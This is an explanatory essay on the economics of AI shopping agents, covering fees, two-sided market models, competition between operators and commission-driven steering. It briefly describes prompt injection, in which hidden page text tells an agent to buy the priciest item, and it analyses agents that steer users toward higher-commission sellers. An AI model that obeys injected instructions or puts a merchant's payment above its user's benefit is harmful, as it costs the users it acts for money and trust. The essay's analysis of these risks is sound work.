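# How Firms with Many Users Could Profit from AI Agents That Make Purchases

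## How a purchase made through an AI agent works

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks for a person. A shopping agent takes a request in ordinary words, searches shops, compares what it finds, chooses what to buy, and pays at the checkout. The amount of supervision varies. Meta launched such an agent, Muse, in the United States and Canada in September 2026, and in November OpenAI gave its agents, which it calls dots, a way to pay.

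Economists have long called a person who hands over a task the principal, and whoever carries it out the agent. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) extends these terms to software that perceives, reasons and acts toward a principal's goals. A shopping agent is a proxy in the everyday sense, like someone who votes, signs or bids on another person's authority. The merchant deals with the software, while the user owes the money and owns the goods. As with any proxy, someone other than the user may also be paying for the agent's services.

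A firm with hundreds of millions of users already has their attention, their accounts and often their payment details, and it already deals with many merchants. Offering those users an agent costs the firm little, and it can collect a small amount on each of a very large number of purchases.

### The parties

| Party | Part in the purchase |
|---|---|
| User | Makes the request, approves the purchase, pays |
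| Agent operator | Runs the agent and has the relationship with the user |
| Model developer | Trains the AI model inside the agent |
| Shopping platform | Brings buyers and merchants together and sets the terms |
| Merchant | Sells and delivers the product |
| Payment processor | Charges the card on the merchant's behalf |
| Card network | Carries the payment between the banks |

One firm can fill several of these roles. OpenAI develops the models behind its own agents, while Shahidi and colleagues note that companies such as Sierra and Harvey adapt models that others trained. These two kinds of operator have different costs, because training a model takes a large sum up front, while running an agent costs money each time it works. Amazon is both a platform and a merchant, so a fee that looks like a payment between two companies may be a transfer within one.

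### From request to refund

A user might ask an AI agent for a good coffee grinder and end up paying $200. That is an ordinary sum for this kind of shopping. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts that the average Muse purchase was over $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*).

Only two charges are possible at the request stage. The operator can charge the user a subscription, and the model developer, if it is a separate firm, can charge the operator for computing. Meta offers Muse for free unless the user wants heavier use or more advanced models.

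The agent then has to find out what is for sale. Some merchants send the operator a product feed, which is a file of prices, stock and descriptions. OpenAI's *Key concepts*, a guide for merchants, allows updates as often as every fifteen minutes, and more detailed entries, such as those with reviews, improve a product's ranking. Other merchants publish a machine-readable profile. Universal Commerce Protocol's *Core Concepts*, the documentation of an open standard for dealings between agents and merchants, describes a profile that lists what an agent can do on the merchant's site, such as search the catalogue, fill a cart or check out. Any agent can use the profile without registering first. If a merchant offers neither a feed nor a profile, the agent browses its website as a person would, and the site's defences against bots may block it, sometimes by accident.

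During the search, the operator could charge merchants for a prominent place in the results. A shopping platform could charge merchants for a listing or charge the operator for access to its catalogue. Websites could also charge automated visitors for reading their pages. Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, already offers a feature that lets site owners do this.

Next the agent picks one grinder, or a shortlist for the user. The operator has the most discretion at this step, so merchants would most like to influence it. Steering means guiding the buyer toward the option that pays the intermediary more. Self-preferencing means that a platform favours its own products over those of rivals that depend on it. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents by who supplies them. A "bowling-shoe" agent comes from the marketplace, like the shoes a bowling alley lends out. It works smoothly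 there but may ignore a better offer elsewhere. A "bring-your-own" agent goes with the user from shop to shop.

Muse resembles a bring-your-own agent in that it buys from merchants Meta does not own. But Meta intends to charge those merchants, so it would have a financial interest in the sales. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) classifies Meta as a platform company, a business that stands between users and the products, services and content they want.

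Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which Stripe says it built with OpenAI and Meta, the agent opens a checkout session with the merchant. The merchant's systems then calculate the total, including discounts, tax and shipping, according to the protocol's *Architecture*. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the next steps in OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet. The user, who has stored a card once, sees the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the merchant receives the real card number. The merchant's payment processor then charges the $200.

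The merchant remains the merchant of record, meaning that it owns the transaction and is financially liable for it. It pays the processor a fee, usually a percentage plus a fixed amount, and part of that money goes to the card network and the bank that issued the card. A commission would be an additional fee that the merchant pays to an intermediary for each completed sale, usually a percentage of the price. Endertech, a vendor that advises online shops, calculated that the 4% fee on an earlier OpenAI service, Instant Checkout, came to $4 on a $100 order. The same rate would come to $8 on the grinder. OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now.

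Some purchases finish outside the agent. OpenAI recommends that most developers who sell through ChatGPT plugins send buyers to the merchant's own checkout page. This makes it harder for the agent's operator to collect a commission, because the operator depends on the merchant to report which visitors bought something.

The user may also be absent when the agent buys. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for securing payments by agents, covers both cases with a "mandate", a digitally signed record of what the user authorised. If the user is present, they approve the exact checkout. If not, they sign limits beforehand, and the agent later signs a specific purchase within those limits. The merchant must check that the grinder meets every limit before completing the order. The agent may not present the same permission again until it has received a rejection, which stops it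 from buying two grinders on one authorisation.

Delivery works much as it does for other online purchases. The merchant packs and ships the grinder, pays for shipping or bills the user for it, and sends status updates to the agent. If the grinder arrives broken, the user can ask the agent to start a return, provided the merchant has granted that permission. Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for developers, rates starting a return as high-risk, the same level as completing a purchase. The merchant then refunds the $200 through its processor. Whether the operator gives back its $8 depends on its contract with the merchant, which could matter a good deal for products that are often returned, such as clothing.

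If the merchant refuses, the user can dispute the charge with the card issuer. Wallet users keep the card's usual protections, and under AP2 the signed mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what each side saw. It is less clear who bears the loss when the agent makes a mistake. MIT IDE's *AI Agents Want to Shop for You* reported in 2026 that banks, merchants and payment networks were still negotiating whether and how their existing rules on fraud and chargebacks should apply to agents.

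### Why an existing user base helps

The programmer Jeff Kaufman (2023), in *AI Intermediation*, described this business before any of these products existed. He began with Google, which makes more than half its money from search advertising. People often turn to Google when they are about to spend, and at its scale even a slight influence on their decisions brings in enormous sums. Kaufman thought AI assistants could be better intermediaries still, and he sketched the plan a startup might follow:

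1. Find a narrow area where an assistant can be so useful that people recommend it to friends. His example was house-hunters buried in emails about new listings. Whether there is any money in it does not matter yet.
2. Expand into neighbouring areas by asking the keenest users where else they lose time.
3. Where an area has a natural commercial side, send merchants a lot of traffic in exchange for a small discount, and keep part of the discount. Tell users about it, to stay out of trouble with the US Federal Trade Commission.
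4. Keep focused and execute better than a crowded field of competitors.
5. End up buying things for a large number of people, with wide discretion over what to buy. They are happy with the purchases, and the position of trusted intermediary earns the money.

In the third step of the grinder purchase, the merchant might take $10 off the $200 price. The operator keeps $6 of that, and the user pays $196. The merchant receives $190, as it would if it had charged the full price and paid a 5% commission, but here the user gets $4 of the $10.

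Kaufman was writing about startups, and his first two steps are the slow and expensive work of winning users. A large consumer platform already has users, so it can begin near the third step. Rijo (2026) reported in *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only*, the day after Muse became available, that Meta had put its buying agent inside WhatsApp, the messaging service it owns, for US users. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and many already use it to compare products. Such a firm can also make its agent the default, the service a user gets without choosing one. Kaufman's experience also suggests that startups are at a disadvantage. He wrote his post after helping a friend plan a startup of this kind, which could not raise money because the field was so crowded.

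But the startup would have earned its users' trust by doing what the incumbent skips. Kaufman had not yet found an assistant he would trust to act for him, and he worried about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message to hijack an agent that reads it. A grinder's product page might contain invisible instructions to buy the most expensive model. He expected companies to build trustworthy assistants as they improved reliability and "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check.

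The payment systems of 2026 deal with part of this. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires the user's consent screen to run on ordinary, predictable code with no AI model involved. A token with a spending cap limits how much can be stolen. These measures don't stop a hijacked agent from recommending a bad grinder within the budget, and the user would approve the purchase because the product looks plausible and the price is acceptable.

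An agent that is cheap to distribute can still be expensive to run. A 1% commission on the grinder is $2, which would add up to $2.4 billion a year if 100 million people each made one such purchase a month. But the $2 has to cover the computing for that purchase and for all the searches that don't lead to one, and Osmonbekov describes Muse as expensive to run.

### Four sources of income

Charging commission is the most direct way for an agent's operator to profit. Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. An operator that relies on commission earns nothing when its agent only gives advice, so it benefits when the user buys something, especially from a merchant that pays a higher rate.

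An operator can also charge merchants for placement, meaning a better chance of reaching the shortlist. The merchant pays whether or not a sale follows, as it does for a search advertisement. The operator's take rate is the total of its placement fees and commissions as a share of the value of sales, so an operator could advertise a low commission and still have a high take rate. Payment for placement also conflicts more than any other income with the agent's role as the user's proxy. If the $200 grinder is on the shortlist because its maker paid, the agent is acting for the maker instead of the user.

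Subscription revenue comes from users. Shahidi and colleagues expect some operators to offer a limited free agent and a full-featured paid one, with paying users covering the cost of serving free users. A subscription gives the operator no reason to prefer one merchant over another. But relying on subscriptions loses the advantage of having many users, since most users of a free service never pay for it.

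The last source is advertising sold outside the purchase. An agent's operator learns what users wanted, what they turned down and what price they accepted, and a firm that sells advertising could use this information to target its ads better. This would suit Meta, whose advertising brought in $63.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Such a firm might even benefit from charging merchants nothing for the agent and earning the money back from advertising. Users would give up some privacy, which is harder to notice than a fee.

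### Three conditions for profit

Users have to delegate purchases, and the evidence on whether they do comes mainly from company accounts. Meta reported that more than 10 million people set up Muse in its first six weeks, that a quarter of them use it daily and that shopping is the most common use. Those figures don't show how many people bought anything, how many bought again, or whether the agent chose the product or fetched one the user had already named. If the agent only fetches products, the firm has little influence over purchases that it could sell. Delegation is also still partial. OpenAI requires users to approve every Wallet purchase, though it expects them eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, category or time. Experiments with AI shoppers help show whether that would be wise, because researchers can include a known best option and check whether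 the agent picks it.

Merchants have to agree to pay a commission. A merchant gains from an incremental sale, one it would not have made without the intermediary, but loses the commission on a sale it would have made anyway. Retailers are deciding whether to let agents shop with them and on what terms, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026). Albu (2026), in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*, reported that Shopify, whose software runs many merchants' online stores, opened them to Meta's Muse, while Amazon blocked it. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, conceded that adoption "will likely be uneven" among businesses wary of losing their customer relationships. Mobile Dev Memo's *The Prosperous Society, Part 2* goes further and calls shopping agents with no tie to a retail platform a mirage.

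Products already on the market show which merchants allow AI agents and what those merchants paid, but a merchant that allows an agent that charges nothing has not agreed to pay a fee. Court and regulatory records are evidence on whether a platform may legally block agents. Measuring how many sales would not have happened without the agent requires a field study that compares sales with and without it.

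Even with willing users and merchants, a firm can keep charging the fee only if rivals do not undercut it. Shahidi and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the fee will last. Human agents can charge a percentage of the deal because the best ones are scarce and because the prospect of a large payment makes people work harder. Software can be copied at almost no cost and does not need that motivation. They allow an exception for agents whose results improve with more computing, which could command a higher price when the stakes are large. OpenAI takes no cut for now, so merchants can already point to a free alternative.

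The terms an agent can set for merchants depend largely on whether users single-home (use one agent) or multi-home (use several). If users single-home, a merchant can reach them only through that agent and has to accept its terms. Economic models can be used to calculate the fee that results in either case and its pass-through, meaning how much of the fee ends up in the price buyers pay. But whether users single-home is itself an assumption in these models. Evidence on that has to come from field studies and court findings about older services, such as search engines and app stores, where users have had years to switch.

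## Models of who pays the fee and how high it can go

An agent operator could collect its fee from users, merchants or both. Economists have studied this choice since the early 2000s in work on two-sided markets, where an intermediary has to attract two groups that want to deal with each other. A credit card network, for example, needs shops to accept its card before shoppers will carry it, and vice versa. *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2002; journal version 2003) set out the model that much later work builds on. Its main example is payment cards, and an operator that charges merchants for agent orders is in much the same position as a card network.

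### Dividing the fee between users and merchants

The model starts from every pair of a user and a merchant who could do business through the agent. For each purchase, the operator charges the user p_B (B for buyer) and the merchant p_S (S for seller), and incurs a cost of c. Either fee can be negative, meaning the operator pays a reward. A purchase goes through the agent only if both sides find it worthwhile, so the number of purchases is proportional to the share of users who accept their fee multiplied by the share of merchants who accept theirs. If a tenth of users leave, the operator also loses a tenth of its income from merchants.

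The operator's profit is highest when

p_B + p_S − c = p_B/e_B = p_S/e_S

The left side is the operator's margin on a purchase. Each e is an elasticity, the percentage of users or merchants who leave when their fee rises by 1%. The ratio e/p is the proportion who leave when the fee rises by a dollar. At the best fees, an extra dollar drives away the same proportion of users as of merchants. If it drove away a larger proportion of users, the operator could shift a dollar of the fee from users to merchants and handle more purchases at the same margin.

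Suppose that merchants' gains from an agent order are spread evenly from $0 to $20, and that each purchase costs the operator $2. The most eager users would pay $6 to have the agent shop for them, and the most reluctant would want $10 to accept it.

| Fee to user | Best fee to merchant | Operator's margin | Users who take part | Merchants who take part | Profit per 100 possible purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
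| $2 | $10 | $10 | 25% | 50% | $125 |
| $0 | $11 | $9 | 37.5% | 45% | $152 |
| −$2 | $12 | $8 | 50% | 40% | $160 |

The operator earns most by paying users $2 per purchase. At those fees, charging one more dollar would drive away an eighth of the users and an eighth of the merchants. If the agent is free to users, the operator earns 95% as much and avoids paying people who might place orders just to collect the reward. In Kaufman's plan for a startup, the merchant gives up $10 and the user gets $4 of it, which amounts to a merchant fee of $10 and a user fee of minus $4.

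Users often pay nothing because the merchant's fee already covers the cost of serving them. With a merchant fee of $11 and a cost of $2, the operator makes $9 before it charges the user anything. Adding a $1 user charge would earn $1 more from each user who stays but lose the $9 from each user who leaves. Rochet and Tirole list many businesses that work this way, including newspapers, free television and shopping malls with free parking. Makers of personal computer operating systems instead earned their money from users and gave software developers cheap tools and support.

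The merchant's fee also depends on who the users are. Rochet and Tirole show that when some buyers are especially valuable to sellers, a monopoly platform charges sellers more and buyers less. American Express could charge shops more than Visa did because shops wanted its corporate cardholders. An agent like Muse, whose users spend over $200 per purchase on average, also gives shops access to valuable customers.

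All this assumes that the merchant can't add its fee to the price of agent orders. If it could, the user would end up paying the whole fee, however the operator divided it between them. Card networks often forbade shops to charge extra for card payments, and the model assumes the same rule.

### Rival operators with loyal users

The table describes a single operator. Adding a second doesn't push the merchant's fee down if each user relies on one agent and merchants deal with all of them. Armstrong (2006) called this situation a competitive bottleneck and wrote that "platforms have monopoly power over providing access to their singlehoming customers" (quoted in Belleflamme and Peitz, 2017, *Platform Competition*).

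Suppose two operators, A and B, have half the users each and nobody uses both. A merchant that refuses A loses all of A's users, because it can't reach them through B. If A cuts its fee from $11 to $9, it gains merchants that were unwilling to pay $11. But it takes no business from B, because every merchant willing to pay $11 was already dealing with both. A therefore faces the same trade-off as a single operator and charges $11.

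The operators compete for users instead. A user who buys something once a month, at a margin of $9, brings in $108 a year. A would rather spend part of that on the user than lose all of it to B, and B has the same incentive. They might offer better models, discounts or free computing. If users switch easily, most of the $108 goes to the user.

Merchants can pay high fees while operators make little profit. To keep the fees as profit, an operator has to retain its users for less than a rival would spend to win them. An operator whose agent is the default in an app that people open every day has a good chance of doing that.

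Armstrong and Wright (2007), in *Two-sided markets, competitive bottlenecks and exclusive contracts*, derive this arrangement instead of assuming it. If merchants see the platforms as interchangeable and buyers do not, each buyer chooses one platform and merchants join several. The platforms subsidise buyers, and the merchants keep none of the gains from trade. A merchant that would earn $20 from an agent order before fees would pay the full $20 in fees.

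Belleflamme and Peitz caution that sellers do not always lose when they can join several platforms. Their simplest case leaves out any benefit that buyers and sellers bring each other. Two platforms stand at opposite ends of a line, and joining one takes a seller more effort the further away it is, up to the equivalent of $10 for the full distance. If each platform is worth $18 to a seller before subtracting that effort, and costs nothing to run, each charges $10 when sellers must choose one platform and $9 when they can join both. When sellers must choose, a platform that cuts its price has to win sellers from its rival, and each further seller likes the rival's offer better than the last one did. The cut therefore attracts fewer sellers than it would if their only alternative were to stay out.

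In the fuller model, letting sellers join both platforms raises the fee for either buyers or sellers and lowers it for the other group. Sellers may gain even if their fee rises, because they reach more buyers. Belleflamme and Peitz also find that buyers lose whenever platforms benefit from forbidding sellers to join a rival. That is a reason to watch for exclusive deals between agent operators and large merchants.

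Personal computers are the standard counterexample to the bottleneck model. Users pay, although the model implies that developers should, since most people use one operating system and most developers write for several. Belleflamme and Peitz consider this compatible with the model. If a platform is worth little without a wide choice of software, its operator has good reason to offer developers generous terms. Similarly, if an agent can't buy from the shops its users like best, its operator may have to keep merchant fees low until it can.

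### What one merchant would pay

The most a merchant will pay depends on its profit and on whether it would have made the sale without the agent. Suppose it earns $20 on a $100 item before any agent fee. If it would not have received any of the agent's orders otherwise, it will pay up to $20 per order.

Suppose half of those customers would have bought from the merchant anyway. The merchant earns $2,000 minus fees on 100 agent orders. If it refuses the agent, 50 customers still come and it earns $1,000. It will therefore pay at most $1,000 in fees, or $10 on each of the 100 orders, including the 50 it would have received anyway.

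In general, the highest acceptable fee equals the profit per order multiplied by the share of orders that are incremental, meaning the seller would not otherwise have received them. For a $100 item that earns a $20 profit, the highest acceptable fee is $2 if one order in ten is incremental. A 4% commission on this item is $4, so it pays for itself if at least one order in five is incremental. At the same commission, a grocer that earns $5 on a $100 basket would need at least four in five.

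These figures are for a merchant with no competitors, but an agent can also move sales between merchants. Suppose two shops sell the same grinder and earn $20 on each one. Of 100 people who now use an agent, 50 used to buy from each shop. The agent charges shops $8 per sale and buys only from those that accept the fee.

- If both shops refuse, each earns $1,000.
- If one accepts, it gets all 100 orders and earns $1,200, and the other earns nothing.
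- If both accept, they split the orders again and earn $600 each.

Each shop does better by accepting, whatever the other does, so both accept and both end up $400 worse off. The agent's sales added nothing to the two shops' combined total, but each shop risked losing all of its agent sales to the other by refusing. With a fee between $10 and $20, neither shop would want to accept first, but once one had, the other would follow. This helps explain why merchants care so much about which competitors let agents in. It also means that a merchant can correctly measure that the agent is worth paying for, even when merchants as a group would be better off without it.

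### When users ask two agents

Suppose the merchant is again deciding whether to accept orders from agent A, and half of those orders would come to the merchant's own website if it refused. Some of A's users have also begun asking agent B, which charges $4 per order. If the merchant refuses A, then of every 100 orders A was bringing, 50 come direct, 30 come through B, and 20 disappear. The merchant earns 50 × $20 plus 30 × $16, or $1,480. It earned $2,000 before fees with A, so A can charge at most $5.20 per order. That limit would be $10 if nobody asked B, and $4 if B charged nothing, as OpenAI does for now.

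Rochet and Tirole include this effect in their formula for competing platforms. They measure buyers' loyalty to a platform by the share who would stop buying through any platform if theirs became unavailable. The operator's margin on the merchant's side becomes p_S/e_S multiplied by that share. In the earlier example, with a free agent and a cost of $2 per purchase, two equal rivals settle on the following fees.

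| Users who would be lost if their agent were unavailable | Fee to merchant |
|---|---|
| 100% | $11.00 |
| 50% | $8.00 |
| 25% | $5.60 |
| 0% | $2.00 |

Two rival operators both charge what a single operator would if every user is loyal to one of them, but the fee falls to the cost of handling the purchase if no users are loyal. It falls because, if operator A charges more than operator B, some merchants drop A and rely on B to reach the users who ask both, and B gets those orders.

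*The importance of consumer multi-homing (joint purchases) for market performance* (Anderson, Foros and Kind, 2018) reaches a similar result for media. When people watch two television channels or buy two magazines, each channel or magazine can charge advertisers only for the additional value it provides, because advertisers will pay less to reach someone they have already reached elsewhere.

American Express provides a historical case. During the 1990s, more of its customers also acquired a Visa card or a MasterCard, so a shop would lose fewer sales by refusing Amex, and the gap between Amex's fees and those of its rivals narrowed. Rochet and Tirole offer this only as "casual empiricism". Other things changed in the card business during the decade, and a proper test would need to separate their effects.

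For agents, the relevant measure is the share of users who would consult a second agent about a particular purchase. To a merchant, a user who has two agents but always asks the same one is as loyal as a user who has only one.

### One price for everyone

Merchants usually charge the same price whether a customer buys directly or through an intermediary. *Price Coherence* (Edelman and Wright, 2015) analyses how this affects prices. In one of its examples, a flight costs the same through an online travel agency as from the airline, so the traveller saves nothing by booking direct. Most airlines feel they would lose too many sales by leaving the agency, so they stay and pay its fee. Travellers and airlines end up using the agency even when they could easily have found each other and the fee exceeds what the service is worth.

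The same can happen with an AI agent. Suppose a product costs $100 when bought direct, the operator charges the merchant $8 per order, and merchants compete strongly enough that they pass all their costs on to buyers. The agent saves the user effort worth $3. If merchants charged $100 for direct orders and $108 for agent orders, nobody would pay the extra $8 to save $3 worth of effort, so the operator would have no customers.

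If the merchant charges a single price and 50 of its 100 buyers use the agent, it owes $400 in fees and covers them by raising the price from $100 to $104 for everyone. Those who buy direct then pay $4 for a service they don't use. Using the agent would save them effort at no extra cost, so they have reason to switch. Once they all do, the price is $108, and each buyer pays $8 for something worth $3.

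Competition between operators makes this worse in Edelman and Wright's model. Each operator tries to attract buyers with larger benefits, such as rebates, and recovers the cost from merchants. The merchants then raise prices for everyone, but a user comparing agents sees only the rebates.

This example assumes full pass-through. With less competition, merchants would absorb part of the fee, and a percentage commission can leave prices unchanged. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a platform that earns commission on the products it hosts while an AI agent can also buy from an outside seller. Commissions don't affect prices in this model because of its assumption that supplying one more unit costs the seller nothing. The seller therefore sets the price that maximises its revenue, which is the same whether it keeps 100% of that revenue or 96%.

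That fits downloaded software better than coffee grinders. For a merchant whose product costs $80 to supply, a 4% commission affects pricing as if that cost had risen to $83.33 ($80 divided by 0.96). The share of the extra $3.33 that buyers pay depends on how easily they can go elsewhere. Guo and colleagues also take the commission rate and the sellers' participation as given, so their model is more useful for studying how an agent affects competition between products than for predicting the fee.

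### Entering with an existing user base

A new operator has to attract users and merchants at the same time, which economists call the chicken-and-egg problem. Users want an agent that can buy from many merchants, and merchants have little reason to connect to an agent that few people use.

Suppose that connecting to an agent costs a merchant $5,000, that the merchant keeps $12 of the $20 it earns on each order after paying an $8 fee, and that one in a thousand of the agent's users places an order with it in a year. The merchant needs 417 orders to recover the $5,000, which takes about 417,000 users. A startup with 20,000 users would bring it 20 orders, worth $240 after fees. An operator with 10 million users would bring it 10,000 orders, worth $120,000. The large operator can charge the $8 fee, while the startup would have to pay the merchant $4,760 to get it to connect.

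Caillaud and Jullien (2003) studied competition between intermediaries that match buyers with sellers. A newcomer in such a market can "divide and conquer" by paying one side to join before the other arrives, then recovering the money once it does. This is expensive, and it can fail if the people it has paid leave before the other side arrives. A firm that already has hundreds of millions of users can pay much less or nothing. But merchants care about orders, and people who use the firm's messaging app don't automatically shop through its agent. Only a small part of Meta's audience set up Muse in its first weeks.

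According to Rochet and Tirole, Caillaud and Jullien also found that a dominant intermediary trying to keep rivals out does better by charging for transactions than for registration. An operator that earns commissions on sales can let everyone join free, or even pay them to join, which leaves a rival with little to offer that users don't already have. In Caillaud and Jullien's analysis, competition was more intense when intermediaries could not prevent people from using several of them.

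Jullien added that a rival is more dangerous to the incumbent if it can charge different people different prices. The rival could offer lower prices to the small group of users who shop most, or to the merchants most unhappy with the incumbent's fees, without cutting its price for everyone else. That threat can reduce the incumbent's profits so much that it would prefer to make its platform compatible with the rival's.

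Two features of AI agents make entry easier than these models suggest. An agent that uses a merchant's ordinary website needs no agreement with the merchant, so a newcomer can offer a wide choice of shops from the first day. And a merchant with a Universal Commerce Protocol profile would spend the $5,000 in the example only once for all agents, so the startup's 20 orders would be worth having. But an agent that buys without an agreement collects no commission, so a newcomer that starts this way still has to find out whether merchants will pay.

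An existing user base can even lead an operator to charge merchants less at first. In the United States, banks' customers already carried cash machine cards that also worked as debit cards, but shops had to install expensive keypads to accept them. The debit networks therefore set low fees to attract shops. Meta and OpenAI also have the users already, while merchants are still undecided.

### Where the assumptions may fail

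A merchant could charge more for orders that come through an agent. The fee would then be limited by what the agent is worth to the user, $3 in the pricing example, rather than by what the order is worth to the merchant. Rochet and Tirole note that shops seldom charge extra for cards even where they are allowed to, as in Britain. Merchants may be less reluctant to charge extra for agents. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the merchant's own systems calculate the total for each order, so adding $8 to an agent's order would take little effort, and the merchant would not risk annoying a customer at the till.

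Operators can resist surcharges by requiring merchants to offer the same price through the agent as elsewhere, though several European countries have banned this type of clause for hotel booking sites. They can also build agents that compare prices across shops, so that a merchant with a surcharge loses the order to one without. Price comparison works only while enough merchants don't add a surcharge.

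Merchants may also add charges that only some customers pay. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026) simulates a market in which only some buyers have an AI assistant and only some can avoid a fee. If agents are better than people at spotting an optional extra in the basket, merchants could earn more of their income from shoppers without agents. Price coherence also leaves these shoppers worse off, because they help pay for a service they don't use.

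A seller can also refuse to deal with the agent. Dryden, Padilla and Vasconcelos argue that fear of bottlenecks in online marketplaces is often misplaced, because sellers can leave, list fewer products, sell through their own sites or raise their prices on the marketplace, and a marketplace that loses popular products soon loses buyers. This fits large brands. Their customers look for them by name, so few of their agent orders are incremental and they lose little by refusing. A small shop that sells the same grinder as forty others is in the position of the two shops above, because if it refuses, its orders go to a competitor and the operator loses nothing. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* also mentions lawsuits against buying agents and technical barriers to bots, both of which big companies can more easily afford.

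Dryden and colleagues also cite a survey by Oxera, an economic consulting firm, in which most respondents used two or more websites when buying online. Few saw any barrier to doing so, and those who stayed with one marketplace mostly said it suited them best. Dryden and colleagues conclude that such people are not locked in. These shoppers could leave if the marketplace got worse, but while they stay, merchants find them just as hard to reach elsewhere as shoppers who are stuck. The survey also covered marketplaces, which shoppers can compare themselves in a few minutes. People use an agent to avoid that work, so they may compare agents less often than they compare shops. However, software could easily send the same request to several agents at once.

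The models also cover only one purchase at a time, although a merchant may hope that a customer who first buys through the agent will order directly next time. The merchant has the buyer's address and can put a discount code in the parcel. If each order brings $20 in profit and a new customer places two more orders directly, the first order was worth $60 to the merchant, which could reasonably pay a commission far above its profit on that sale. If the customer returns to the agent every time, each order is worth $20 and the merchant pays a fee on each. The worst case for the merchant is a regular customer who starts ordering through the agent, because the merchant would have made the sale anyway and any fee is a loss. The operator has the opposite interest, since it earns more from every customer who gets used to asking the agent first. A contract that let merchants pay only for new customers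 would settle much of this conflict, provided both sides could agree on who is new.

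## Models of which seller an agent picks and how platforms respond

An operator that earns commissions also influences which merchant gets the order. Suppose seller A's coffee grinder is worth $30 more to the user than its price, and A pays the operator $2 per sale. Seller B's grinder is worth $25 more than its price, and B pays $5. An operator that counts each dollar of the user's benefit as w dollars of its own income compares 30w + 2 with 25w + 5. It picks B whenever w is below 0.6, which leaves the user $5 worse off and earns the operator $3 more.

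The threshold of 0.6 is the extra commission divided by the user's loss. If B's grinder left the user $29 better off, the threshold would be 3, so even an operator that cared twice as much about the user's money as about its own would pick B. Steering is therefore hardest to prevent when each user loses the least. B can also raise its commission. An operator with a w of 0.8 would pick A at the original commissions, but B could win the order by paying just over $6.

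### What raises the weight on the user's benefit

Much of w comes from the money the operator would lose if the user left. Suppose the operator expects to earn $60 from a user over the next year, and each dollar the user loses to a bad pick makes the user one percentage point more likely to leave. Picking B costs the user $5, so it costs the operator an expected 5% of $60, or $3, which equals the extra commission. This operator has a w of 0.6 because it loses $0.60 for each dollar the user loses.

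Reputation protects users only if they find out about bad picks. If they discover one bad pick in four, w falls to 0.15. Users can check the price of a flight in a minute, but a user who is content with B's grinder will probably never hear of A's.

Competition makes it easier for users to leave, but it also reduces the income the operator loses when one does. If a good alternative doubles the chance that a user leaves, and competition for users halves the yearly income from each one, w stays at 0.6.

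A subscription increases the income at stake. A user who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year, which would put w at 2.4 in this example. Hagiu and Jullien (2013), in *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition*, similarly conclude that platforms that charge consumers for access have weaker incentives to show them products that suit them less well. But an operator that collects both subscriptions and commissions would still pick B when the two grinders are nearly equal.

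Disclosure lets the user see that B pays more, so they can ask about A or trust the recommendation less. It also changes how much sellers are willing to pay, and this second effect can be larger.

### Sellers who compete for the recommendation

In *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, Inderst and Ottaviani (2011) model two sellers who can reach a customer only through an adviser. One product suits the customer better, and only the adviser has any information about which. The adviser earns commissions but also has a reason to make a suitable sale, such as avoiding fines, keeping future business, or meeting professional standards.

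Suppose a suitable sale is worth $10 more to the adviser than an unsuitable one. If sellers A and B pay the same commission, the adviser recommends the product that is more likely to suit the customer. If B pays $3 more, the adviser recommends B's product unless it is at least 65% sure that A's is the better match.

When the two sellers have equal costs, they pay equal commissions, and the advice is as good as it would be without commissions. They pay the adviser more if it cares less about the customer. When one seller has lower costs, it can afford a higher commission and wins more recommendations, which is partly desirable because its product costs less to make. Inderst and Ottaviani find that disclosure always lowers commissions, especially the more efficient seller's. Disclosure then makes the outcome worse if the adviser already cares a lot about suitability, but improves it if the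 adviser cares little. In practical terms, according to Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, disclosure is good policy where a broker's reputation doesn't matter.

By that reasoning, disclosure would help most with agents whose users can't judge the results. But the customers in this model understand the adviser's incentives and allow for them, even when commissions are hidden. People using a free shopping agent may not, so hidden commissions could be more harmful than the model implies.

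Commissions can also raise prices. Teh and Wright (2022), in *Intermediation and Steering*, study an intermediary that considers both prices and commissions when it recommends sellers. Suppose a grinder costs its seller $80 and sells for $100 with a $5 commission, so the seller keeps $15. If the seller raises the price to $105 and the commission to $9, it keeps $16. The user pays $5 more and the operator earns $4 more, so an operator with a w below 0.8 prefers this seller to one that still charges $100. The other seller can then do the same.

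Each additional seller adds to this contest, and Teh and Wright find that prices rise with the number of sellers, the reverse of the usual pattern. Consumers gain from the intermediary only if searching for themselves would have taken enough effort. If the contest adds $10 to the price, the agent is worth using only for people who would otherwise have spent more than $10 worth of effort searching. A cap on commissions, one of the policies they examine, would help. If no seller could pay more than $5, sellers could not win the recommendation by raising prices to fund larger commissions.

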